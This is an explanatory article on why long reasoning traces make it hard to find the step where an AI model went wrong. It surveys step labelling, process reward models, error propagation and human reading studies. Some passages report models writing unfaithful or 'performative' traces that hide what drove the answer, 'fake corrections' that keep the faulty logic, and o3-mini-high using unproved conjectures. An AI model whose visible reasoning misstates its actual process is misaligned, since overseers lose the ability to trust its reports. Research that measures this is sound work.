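# Why long, verbose reasoning traces make it hard to find where AI models go wrong

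## Reasoning traces, steps and the two ways of scoring them

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes while it works towards an answer. On a hard problem in mathematics or science, the trace may run to thousands of words. Most of the benchmarks developers use to compare models ignore it: a program only checks the final answer against the known one. That is enough to rank models, but not to explain why a model failed. To find out, someone has to search the trace for the place where the work went wrong. Can a human reader or an automatic detector still identify the step that caused the wrong answer when the trace has several hundred steps, many of them repetitions, false starts and corrections? And how much of the difficulty comes from the length needed to solve a hard problem, and how much from text that the solution never needed?

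### One wrong step in a short trace

Take a problem from school trigonometry: find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° equals cos 568°. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, print a solution by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. In outline it goes like this:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
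4. Cosine is even, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

The final answer is wrong and should be 152. The rule in step 3 is missing a minus sign, since cos(180° − θ) is −cos θ.

Outcome scoring marks only that final answer as correct or incorrect, and here it is incorrect. Process evaluation judges the steps that led to the answer. A step is the smallest unit a study labels, which is a paragraph here and a sentence or a line in other studies. The first error is the earliest incorrect step, here step 3. Step 4 is harder to judge because its algebra is valid but uses a value that should never have arisen. Zheng and colleagues looked only for the earliest error because the correctness of later steps is disputable.

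In the cosine problem, the first error caused the wrong answer because no later step corrected it. But a model can also correct its first error and then make a different one that leads to the wrong answer. Error attribution means identifying the step that caused the failure and the kind of mistake made there, which requires more than finding the first error.

Two kinds of model can do the judging. A process reward model is trained to score each step for correctness; it is called a "reward" model because developers use such scores to train other models or to choose among their solutions. An LLM judge, or critic, is a general language model prompted to assess another model's output. Zheng and colleagues gave the cosine solution to QwQ-32B-Preview, one of the first open models built to reason at length. The model accepted the first two paragraphs, stopped at the third with "Wait a minute, is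 that correct?", went through several other identities, tested the suspect rule on 30°, found that it failed and identified the right paragraph. It also made a small mistake, describing cos θ = cos(360° − θ) as a symmetry about 360° when it is a symmetry about 180°. Because this didn't affect the model's conclusion, outcome scoring would pass the critique, but a strict check of its steps would flag it.

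### Where step labels came from

Researchers were labelling reasoning steps before the long traces they now label existed. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind measured two error rates on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The first was the share of problems with a wrong final answer, and the second, the trace error rate, was the share of correctly answered problems whose trace contained a wrong step. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. The instructions defined this as a step that is incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect. The training set contained 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels,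 about six per solution.

That labelling rule, which marks every step after the first mistake as wrong, is reasonable for a solution that goes from the problem to the answer without backtracking. But when a model abandons a bad approach and starts again, the rule also marks the steps of its recovery as wrong.

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI did the same kind of work in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, on a far larger scale and with harder problems from the competition-mathematics dataset MATH. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly eleven labels per solution. Labellers could mark a step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral used for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. Lightman and colleagues first trained the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on its own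 line, so that labellers could handle the steps one at a time. Because a reward model learns little from obvious errors, they mostly showed labellers "convincing" failures, which were solutions that had a wrong final answer but that the current process reward model rated highly.

Here too, supervision stopped at the first incorrect step. Lightman and colleagues wanted a fair comparison with training on final answers alone, and feedback on later mistakes would have given the process method an additional advantage. They also wanted to keep labelling costs down. When the final answer can't easily be checked, a labeller has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct.

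ProcessBench turned the search for the first error into a test for detectors. Each of its 3,400 cases is a problem with a solution divided into steps, and the detector must return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. Mistakes in calculation count as errors, and so do invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing conditions or justifications. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two sets at Olympiad level, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The headline score goes by the name F1, but it is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on the solutions that contain an error and one on those that do not, so a detector that flags everything scores badly, as does one that flags nothing. (Elsewhere F1 usually combines precision, the share of flagged steps that are real errors, with recall, the share of real errors that the detector flags.)

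Even with short solutions, the labels were hard to get right. Some models broke their text after every line and others put several inferences in one paragraph, so Zheng and colleagues had another model redo the paragraph breaks before anyone read the solutions. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but hesitated over problems whose solutions they did not know, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each case, with up to two more if they disagreed. The researchers kept a case only if three annotators gave the same answer, and discarded about 30%. Among the faulty solutions they kept, the first three annotators had all agreed on 67% of those from GSM8K and 48% of those from Omni-MATH.

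The labels also show how much outcome scoring can miss. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on GSM8K and 51.8% did on Omni-MATH.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses ProcessBench's first-error task to evaluate a new process reward model. But the twelve models that wrote the benchmark's solutions were of an earlier kind, ordinary instruction-following models from the Qwen and LLaMA families. Their solutions mostly go from the problem to an answer without going back. They average between 5.1 and 8.9 steps, depending on the source of the problems and whether the solution is faulty, and even among the faulty OlympiadBench solutions only 9% have fifteen or more steps.

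### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are trained to write a long trace before they answer. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, the research group Epoch AI reports that turning on extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write ten to twenty times as many tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

The change is just as large when measured in steps. *Step-Tagging Early-Stopping* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026) split the traces of several open reasoning models at line breaks and counted the pieces. The models had to be open because the method requires the full trace, which some commercial developers hide or replace with a summary. The widest set of counts is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized model trained to imitate the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The last column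 gives the time GPT-4o-mini took to tag every step of one trace with its type.

| Benchmark | Problems | Steps per problem | Tokens per problem (approx.) | Tagging time per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade-school word problems | 14 | 500 | 12 s |
| MMLU-Pro | multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 65 | 2,300 | 56 s |
| MATH500 | competition mathematics | 95 | 3,300 | 80 s |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 187 | 7,300 | 156 s |
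| AIME 2022–24 | a harder mathematics competition | 469 | 13,000 | 399 s |

These counts are not exactly comparable with those of ProcessBench, where a step is a tidied paragraph meant to contain one complete inference. In these traces, the text between two line breaks averages 28 to 39 tokens and may contain much less than one inference. Still, different step boundaries are unlikely to explain the whole gap between six or seven steps for a MATH problem and ninety-five.

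Scoring methods designed for ten steps can give odd results on several hundred. Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each of its steps is correct. If a reward model gives every step a 99% chance, a trace of 14 steps scores 0.87 and one of 469 steps scores 0.009, even though no step in either trace looks likely to be wrong. DeltaBench, a later benchmark made from long traces, groups consecutive steps into larger segments.

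The added steps also do different things. Belkhiter and colleagues sorted them into 13 types, including restating the problem, recalling a definition, substituting into a formula, exploring an alternative, talking through the plan and verifying a result already reached. Much of this text does not move the solution forward, and a wrong statement in an exploration the model later abandons is a different kind of error from the wrong rule in the cosine problem.

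### Length and verbosity

A trace of 469 steps may be verbose, but the step count alone can't show that. Verbosity is the text beyond what the solution needs, and a hard problem may need a long trace. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measure verbosity in chatbots' visible answers. For each prompt, they write the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient, and count only the characters beyond it. They point out that without such a baseline, a length score mixes necessary content with padding. The method works for a question about the capital of Australia, which has a one-word answer, but nobody can write down the shortest trace that would have let a particular model solve an Olympiad problem.

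Researchers can compare the lengths of traces while holding question difficulty or model ability fixed. On easy questions, some models clearly use more tokens than they need. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to ten times as many on simple knowledge questions. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a benchmark, OckBench, on which reasoning models of the same size and similar accuracy differed by a factor of 3.3 in the number of tokens they used.

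In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) compared shorter and longer traces that followed the same solution plan. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired each shorter trace with one at least 50% longer, using a language model to judge whether the plans matched. Without this matching, longer traces look worse, because a model tends to write more on the attempts that give it trouble. Matching nearly eliminated the difference. On MATH-500, across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer trace was right half a percentage point less often. The distilled DeepSeek models, the family behind the step counts above, were an exception, and their longer traces were right about two points more often. Extra text that restated or elaborated didn't affect which trace in a pair was right, but extra checking sometimes helped. In a separate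 experiment with rewritten traces, wordier versions typically raised accuracy by one to four points, depending on how well the added prose was written.

Belkhiter and colleagues studied the same question by stopping generation once a model had produced a set number of steps of a given type, such as verification. This saved 20 to 50% of the tokens, while accuracy changed by anywhere from a 2% gain to a 12% loss. On average, then, a good part of the text was unnecessary. But the losses suggest that not every check is padding, and it isn't clear that a check will find nothing until it has been done.

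Developers can train reasoning models to be less verbose. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Anthropic substantially reduced verbosity between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The article also reports that OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort used about 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. That December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached a similar score with about 5 million. Part of that drop may reflect a stronger model that needs fewer steps, so the figures are better evidence that traces got shorter than that they contain less padding. In September 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the firm's main index while using 27,000 output tokens per task, compared with Fable's 78,000.

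Models can now reach a given level of performance with shorter traces, but long traces are still common because people keep giving models harder work. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that reasoning models had raised token consumption faster than token prices fell, so the cost of a completed task stopped falling. Current models still write tens of thousands of tokens per problem on the research-style mathematics problems in *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6's failed attempts, the ones someone would want to diagnose, averaged between 74,000 and 102,000 tokens depending on difficulty, and were shortest on the hardest problems.

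## Why errors are hard to pin down in a long trace

Suppose pens cost £2 for three. How much change does someone get from £10 after buying twelve? Twelve pens make four packs, four packs cost £8, and the change is £2. Now suppose a reasoning model writes this:

1. Twelve pens are 12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs.
2. Four packs cost 4 × 2 = £6.
3. So the change is 10 − 6 = £4.
4. Wait, 4 × 2 is 8, so the pens cost £8.
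5. The change is 10 − 8 = £3.

The model's answer of £3 is wrong because of the subtraction in step 5. An annotator following the first-error rule would mark step 2 instead, where the model multiplied wrongly, even though the model corrected that mistake in step 4 and the final answer doesn't use the £6.

An error that is easy to find in a five-step trace is harder to find in a long one. Some of the difficulty comes from length, some from verbosity and some from backtracking, so training a model to write less padding removes only the part that comes from verbosity.

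### Deciding what counts as a step

Someone has to divide a trace into steps before anyone can name the wrong one. Step 4 of the pens trace contains a correction and a new total. If a line break separated them, the trace would have six steps, and the subtraction that makes the final answer wrong would be step 6 instead of step 5. If the model had written steps 2 and 3 as one sentence, a labeller would count one wrong step there instead of two.

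Most studies split a trace into steps at blank lines. As Wang, Singh and colleagues point out in *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a blank line can fall in the middle of a piece of code, a long derivation or a list of cases, and some models rarely use blank lines. A strong language model can place the boundaries instead, but its boundaries change from run to run and it may alter the text it is dividing. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) attributes the uneven step sizes of different models to their tuning data. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), reward models sometimes give a valid step a lower score only because the split fell at an awkward point.

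Two methods of splitting a trace may disagree on only a small share of the boundaries. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a simple program that splits the trace at words such as "Therefore" and "However" and merges very short fragments. On one model's answers to GPQA science questions, the program and GPT-5 Mini agreed on 91.5% of boundaries. At that rate, a trace with 200 boundaries would still have about 17 in dispute.

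*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) treats a sentence as one step unless its clauses do different jobs, so a sentence that states a result and then announces a check becomes two steps. The annotators agreed closely on what each step did and which earlier steps it used. But they all worked from boundaries that one of the researchers had drawn beforehand, so their agreement doesn't show whether they would have divided the text the same way.

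DeltaBench avoids some of this by having people label larger units. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) found that long traces had too many steps for people to label, many of them tiny or of no use to the solution. They used GPT-4 to group the steps into segments by sub-task, about 16 per trace, and asked annotators to judge each segment and note the first wrong step inside it. This makes the labelling manageable, but the segments still depend on where GPT-4 places the sub-task boundaries.

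Even a trace without padding needs dividing, so verbosity isn't the cause here. A longer trace just has more boundaries to argue about.

### One mistake, many wrong steps

Suppose the model had written "so the pens cost £6" three more times before it caught the mistake. A labeller who marks every wrong step would mark three more steps, although the model had made no new mistake.

*CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sorted the steps of 21 reasoning models by function and found that 10 to 20% of steps repeated or re-clarified something, whatever the subject. For each successful trace, it also extracted the shortest chain of steps that was enough to derive the answer. These chains averaged between 7 and 47 steps, depending on the model. The wordiest model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 303 steps per trace, while its shortest chains averaged 12. The gap somewhat overstates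 the padding, since the necessary steps are much easier to pick out once the answer is known.

Some of the repetition looks like checking. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) uses the term "rumination" for DeepSeek-R1's habit of returning to an assumption it has already checked several times. In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), GPT-5 sorted the rechecks in a smaller model's traces by whether they uncovered a mistake or only confirmed an earlier result, and most only confirmed. When the earlier result is wrong, such a recheck repeats the error and adds a statement that it is correct.

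A mistake can also cause more mistakes when later steps build on it. Step 3 of the pens trace subtracts correctly from a wrong cost, so its result is wrong too. In *FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate inherited errors from original ones. One language model found all the errors in a trace, and another scored how likely each earlier error was to have led to each later one. Linking the errors by these scores produced trees, each with one original error at its root. On problems from the 2025 AIME competition, Qwen3-8B's first attempt at a solution contained about seven trees with about seven errors each. On GSM8K's school problems, it contained about one tree with two errors.

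A labeller might mark about fifty wrong steps on an AIME problem where the model made seven separate mistakes. These counts are rough because the trees behind them depend on a model's guesses about which errors led to which. When Jiang and colleagues corrected only an inherited error, the original mistake kept producing new ones, whereas correcting the original mistake slowed the spread. Unlike repetition, inheritance doesn't require any padding, because the solution may need every step that uses the wrong value.

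### Errors that the model repairs

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) applies the first-error rule by labelling the trace up to a given point as wrong if it includes any error. In the pens example, the trace is wrong from step 2 onwards, so it gets the same label after the correction in step 4 as after the fatal subtraction in step 5.

*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) replaced the first-error rule with two others. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on an earlier mistake without fixing it is wrong. Under "error cessation", a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new approach without errors. These rules label the five steps in the pens example right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong. The labels distinguish the slip that was later fixed from the subtraction that led to the answer.

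Yang and colleagues tested how well three existing process reward models handle corrected mistakes, using two sets of solutions that all had correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the model writing the solution had made mistakes and fixed them. The best reward model accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. The acceptance rate fell from 93% to 59% for another and from 79% to 27% for the third.

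Automatic labelling can also make the opposite mistake and mark a wrong step as correct. A common method has a model continue the solution several times from a given step and labels the step correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. A model that continues from 4 × 2 = 6 may correct the error and reach the right answer, £2, so the wrong step is labelled correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to find such corrections and stops counting those continuations as evidence that the step is correct. The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. When Yang and colleagues compared two models, the labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer.

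A reader also can't rely on words like "wait" to tell which errors the model has corrected. Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts telling a model that it had made an error. When the model was on its first solution, 67% of its responses were real corrections and 32% were what they call fake corrections, in which it changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic. In later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64%. In the pens trace, a fake correction would be to write "wait, 4 × 2 is 8" and then subtract 6 anyway.

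An error can also have no effect on the final answer even if the model never visibly corrects it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into traces and let the models continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 27.8% of continuations, the model corrected it in 26.9%, and the model silently bypassed it and answered correctly in the remaining 45.3%. Lee and colleagues studied errors that models made on their own and found that about 80% of them never fed into the final answer.

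Some false statements in a trace aren't mistakes. A model might check its work by writing "suppose the change is £4; then the pens cost £6, which is £1.50 a pack, but a pack costs £2". The supposition is false and so is what follows from it, but the argument is valid. People also find these cases hard to judge. Exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement between annotators in the pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). Annotators for the paper read 237 traces and found 24 with a correct answer and an error somewhere in the reasoning. In eight of these, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model had repaired it. The error undermined the argument for the answer in only two.

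If models often repair early errors, a reader might do better to start from the end of the trace. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) inserted wrong numbers into a small model's GSM8K solutions. A wrong number in the second step lowered accuracy by 15%, and one in the last of four steps lowered it by 52%. This is partly because the last step leaves no room for a correction. Still, the result shows why the earliest error is a poor first guess for the cause of a wrong answer when a model can correct itself.

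All of this comes from backtracking. A concise trace with a single false start already has the problem, as the pens example shows.

### Steps that depend on distant steps

A reader needs the £8 from step 4 and the £10 from the question to check the subtraction in step 5. In a long trace, the values a step uses may be hundreds of steps back, and both £6 and £8 may appear several times in between.

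Lee and colleagues counted an average of 456 steps in the traces that QwQ-32B wrote for AIME problems. Some planning steps set a direction for tens or hundreds of the steps after them. A trace of n steps has n(n − 1)/2 pairs in which the later step could depend on the earlier one, which comes to 10 pairs for the five-step pens trace and 103,740 for a trace of 456 steps. On average, a step draws directly on only one or two earlier ones, so the reader has to find the fewer than 1% of pairs that are direct links.

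*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a participant diagnosing a 97-step trace with software that displays which steps depend on which. She clicked on the wrong answer, followed the highlighted chain back and found an early borrowing mistake that had led to impossible values, such as a digit equal to 10. Along the way, the model had recomputed the tens, hundreds and thousands repeatedly, and several of its corrections had been successful. In a long trace, a step can be far from its premises, and this kind of repetition moves them further apart.

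Checking each line separately doesn't solve this problem. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested the equations stated in models' solutions to maths problems and found that 67.1% of failed traces contained no false equation. When a model had chosen the wrong plan, the test flagged errors less often than it did on correct traces.

### Where an error arises and where it shows

In the pens example, the model might instead misread the price as £2 each. It would then compute 12 × 2 = 24 and 10 − 24 = −14. Both equations are correct, so a checker may not notice the misread price until the last subtraction gives negative change.

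In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the origin of an error from its exposure, the point where it becomes visible. An ordinary forward checker tests whether each step follows from the problem and the steps already accepted, and flags the first step that doesn't. If the wrong step looks plausible at that point, the checker accepts it and flags a later one.

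The PRO method prompts a language model in several stages and needs no training. It divides the trace into blocks and applies the forward checker's test to each, then checks whether the block is a sound basis for the next one. When a block passes the first test but fails the second, PRO splits that pair of blocks into smaller pieces and checks them again. The error shows in the earliest block that still fails. To find where the error began, the model picks up to five candidates from the whole trace, rewrites each one and tests whether the new version fits the surrounding text. It then ranks the candidates and returns the most likely one.

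One test used medical reasoning, where many sensible-sounding statements can follow a wrong early decision. Half of the 450 traces had a planted error, and the other half were unaltered. The table compares PRO with Graph of Verification, a forward checker, using four models as judges.

| Judging model | Planted errors located, forward checker | Planted errors located, PRO | Intact traces accepted, forward checker | Intact traces accepted, PRO |
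|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.6% | 40.0% | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.9% | 38.2% | 80.4% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.8% | 42.2% | 59.1% | 48.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.4% | 27.1% | 88.4% | 86.7% |

PRO located more errors with every model, but it also rejected more intact traces and still missed the origin of most errors. In Wang and colleagues' example, a boy has recent-onset diabetes and the question is what is damaging his islet cells. The planted error is an unsupported causal claim in step 2. Steps 3 and 4 are plausible, but step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a diuretic. The forward checker chose step 5 and PRO chose step 2. A reader could reasonably count the furosemide as a second, separate error, so it can be hard to tell whether one mistake is the origin of another.

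On GSM8K solutions from ProcessBench, PRO located at most six percentage points more errors than the forward checker, and with one judging model it located no more. The best evidence that the gap grows with depth comes from an artificial addition task of adjustable size. The forward checker was slightly ahead at the smallest size, 99.4% to 98.4%, but PRO led at the largest, 56.5% to 46.6%.

Without the final ranking, PRO did worse than a version with none of its additions, so looking for where an error appears is of little use unless the method then traces it back to its source. All these traces are short by the standards of reasoning models, and Wang and colleagues leave longer ones to future work.

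### How false alarms add up

PRO's rejection of intact traces illustrates a more general problem. A checker that judges nearly every step correctly can still reject nearly every long trace that has no errors. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, independently of one another. Its chances of accepting each step multiply, as in the solution scores of Lightman and colleagues, so it flags at least one step in a flawless trace of n steps with probability 1 − 0.99^n. That is about 10% for 10 steps and 99% for 456. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls rejecting a correct step in an error-free solution an over-critical mistake. To keep the chance of such a mistake at 10% over 456 steps, the checker could wrongly flag only about one correct step in 4,300.

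A trace with one real error is not much easier to check. The checker raises four or five false alarms on the other 455 steps, so even if it always catches the real error, only about one flag in five or six marks it.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. A checker that misunderstands a piece of notation will probably flag it each time it appears, and repetitive traces give it many chances. Suppose the false alarms all fall in a tenth of traces, where the checker wrongly flags 10% of correct steps, and it never raises one in the rest. The average is still 1%, but the chance of flagging a flawless trace is very different:

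| Steps in a flawless trace | Flagged, independent mistakes | Flagged, mistakes confined to a tenth of traces | Average number of false alarms, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 7% | 0.1 |
| 95 | 62% | 10% | 0.95 |
| 456 | 99% | 10% | 4.6 |

Correlation of this kind therefore leaves most flawless traces with no false alarms. It doesn't reduce the average number, though, and the other flawless traces have about 46 false alarms each at 456 steps. Running the same checker again won't help much if it misreads the same notation each time.

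Some evidence suggests that models' reasoning errors are correlated. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models tracking a changing state made errors on 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of steps that followed an error. These figures are for the models writing the traces, and a checker's mistakes may cluster more or less.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what someone does in response. *Detection Is Not Enough* calculates this for attempts to repair flagged traces. If repair fixes a share R of the wrong traces and spoils a share D of the right ones, it fixes more traces than it spoils only when precision, the share of flagged traces that are wrong, is above D/(R + D). When repair and damage are equally likely, more than half of the flagged traces have to be wrong. A checker that flags 99% of flawless traces can have a precision only slightly above the share of all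 traces that are wrong.

### When the trace leaves out what drove the answer

The discussion so far assumes that the text shows how the model reached its answer. If it doesn't, a reader could label every step correctly and still not know why the model failed.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer should be yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both questions about a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. It argued from the hemispheres for one question, and for the other it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks plausible alone, but neither mentions the order of the names, which seems to have mattered.

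A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model was far less accurate on one version than on the other, and the gap matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The reasoning models did much better, but passing this test doesn't prove that a trace is faithful. A change of wording may also lead a model to recall different facts, which would produce some of the same contradictions. Longer traces were no more likely to be unfaithful than shorter ones, so unfaithfulness is a separate problem from the difficulties that come with length.

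*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) looked inside nine open models for signs of when they had settled on an answer. The timing often didn't match when the answer appeared in the text. Most commonly, the model had already settled and kept writing. The measure captures only timing, and the models were fairly small. But if a model had settled on £3 before it wrote step 5, then 10 − 8 = 3 would still be the wrong step in the text, and the trace wouldn't show what caused the mistake.

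## What people find when they read traces

One way to learn why a model failed is to have experts read its traces. In 2025, Epoch AI asked 14 mathematicians to read 29 traces that o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model set to high effort, produced while working on FrontierMath problems. OpenAI ran the test and supplied the raw traces. The model reached a correct answer in 13 traces and a wrong one in 16.

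### What the mathematicians saw

A lack of mathematical knowledge wasn't the main problem. Readers gave the model at least three out of five for bringing in relevant results on about 66% of the traces, but it often got their details wrong. About 75% of the traces contained hallucinations, many of them misremembered terms and formulas. One mathematician noticed that the model would name a formula and then write "(…)" in place of the parts it couldn't reproduce. It also tried to fetch information from web addresses that didn't exist.

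About three quarters of the 29 traces, or roughly 22, contained a hallucination. Only 16 traces failed, so at least about six of the 13 correct ones must have contained a hallucination too. A hallucination in a failed trace may therefore not be what made it fail.

The readers also found that the model used conjectures it hadn't proved. In one trace, it reached a correct conjecture by informal reasoning, did not try to prove it, and used it to get the correct answer. Epoch AI calls this "cheesing" and reports it in a substantial minority of the correct traces. The model can do this on FrontierMath because each answer is a number or symbolic expression that a program can check. A detector that looks for false statements would also miss the problem, because the conjecture is true and the calculation that uses it is right.

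Some failures also came from something missing. On a problem about partitions (ways of writing a number as a sum), the model did nearly all the work but didn't add up its results over a range of values. The problem's author wrote that the answer would otherwise have been correct. Only about 18% of the failed traces came that close. One mathematician described the model trying a few favourite ideas and making no real progress once they ran out. It's hard to say which step an annotator should mark in such a trace, because every attempt might be valid even though none solves the problem.

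Omissions are hard to notice even in short texts. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people and six vision-language models could spot three kinds of planted flaw in reasoning about images: a contradiction, a fabrication and a missing premise. Both found the missing premise hardest to spot. The mathematicians had an advantage in noticing omissions because they knew what a proof should contain.

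The readers also found a lot of verbosity. In some traces, the model kept saying in different words that it had finished and that this was definitely the final answer, occasionally redoing arithmetic it had already done. One mathematician compared it to a wordy student in an oral exam, and thought that was "not a bad strategy".

The review covers one model, which is now old, so its 75% figure can't be used to estimate how often current models hallucinate. The figure may not be accurate even for o3-mini-high, because the test used only a subset of FrontierMath and Epoch AI didn't receive all the traces. The published results are ratings and comments, without step labels or a measure of annotator agreement, so they are better evidence of the kinds of failure than of how common each kind is. Repeating the review on newer models may also be difficult because, according to *When the Chain Breaks*,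 OpenAI and Google gave developers only summaries of their models' traces as of March 2026.

### How other readers cope with raw traces

Most people who read a trace know less about the subject than Epoch AI's mathematicians did. *When the Chain Breaks* reports an online survey of nine experienced users of reasoning models, carried out before the paper's diagnostic software was designed. Each participant read a trace containing errors and tried to follow it, find the wrong steps and explain them. Several called the trace too long, repetitive or badly organised. Four said they couldn't connect premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or branched off.

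The nine readers also read in different ways. One first considered whether the model's plan was reasonable, another went to the key assumptions and results, and a third looked for errors where the model repeated itself. Two careful readers could therefore spend an hour each on the same trace and check different parts of it.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested a similar complaint with a larger group in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* They split 100 people into four groups of 25 and showed each group questions and answers with a different kind of explanation: DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, summaries of those traces in under 100 words, explanations written afterwards, or short correct traces that a program had built from the relevant facts. People found the raw traces the hardest to follow and the most tiring. On a five-point scale, the median rating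 for understanding the model's reasoning was 3.46 for raw traces and 4.55 for summaries, and the median rating for mental demand was 4.65 for raw traces and 2.87 for summaries.

The questions needed only one or two facts from a passage, so verbosity probably caused much of these readers' fatigue. But they rated how easy the text was to follow and didn't have to find errors in it, and a summary can be easy to follow because it leaves out the step that went wrong.

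*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested what readers understood after reading traces. Eighteen people each studied three DeepSeek-R1 traces, one as raw text and two in interactive displays. For the displays, another language model grouped the steps into phases, such as a first solution and later verification, and summarised each phase. Readers could open a phase to see the original text.

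Checking made up 65% of the steps in one trace for a problem that only asked how many hair clips someone had sold in two months. People who read raw text misjudged the share of steps spent on checking by a median of 14.6 percentage points. With the displays, the error was 0.3 points, but the displays showed the share. The participants' summaries of the model's strategy are a fairer comparison, and they scored a median of 1.5 out of 2 with the displays and 1 with raw text. Participants also found the displays easier to use, but they weren't significantly faster with them.

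Seventeen of the eighteen readers of the raw text could tell whether the final answer was right, since the problems were easy. Only eleven correctly identified the point in the trace where the model became confident in its answer.

### Software that marks suspicious steps

The researchers who surveyed the nine users went on to build ReasonDiag, the software used to diagnose the 97-step trace described earlier. It treats each sentence as a step and processes a trace in four stages:

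1. A language model sorts the steps by function and sets aside those that make no checkable claim, such as "Let us consider this approach".
2. For each remaining step, a language model picks out the earlier steps it depends on.
3. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence about factual claims. It flags a claim if the sources refute it, conflict or can't be found.
4. A language model translates each inference into formal logic, and a solver called Z3 tests whether the conclusion follows from its premises.

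The last two stages are strict because the researchers preferred false alarms to missed errors. Even a small logical leap or an unstated assumption fails the Z3 test. The interface then shows the flagged steps in red, with arcs leading to the later steps they affect.

To test ReasonDiag's flags, ten annotators labelled the 1,171 checkable sentences in thirteen traces from DeltaBench. They included mistakes that the model later corrected, which DeltaBench's own labels leave out. On average, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors in a trace, but only 31% of its flags were right. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were right.

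The averages include some very poor results. In a trace with 154 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag caught every error, but about 95% of its flags were false. Many of these false flags occurred because it misjudged an early step and then flagged later steps that depended on it. Across the test, such chains accounted for about 44% of false flags. Real errors can spread through a trace in the same way, so a long run of flagged steps may come from one early mistake by either the model or the detector. The reader has to go back to the first flagged step to find out which.

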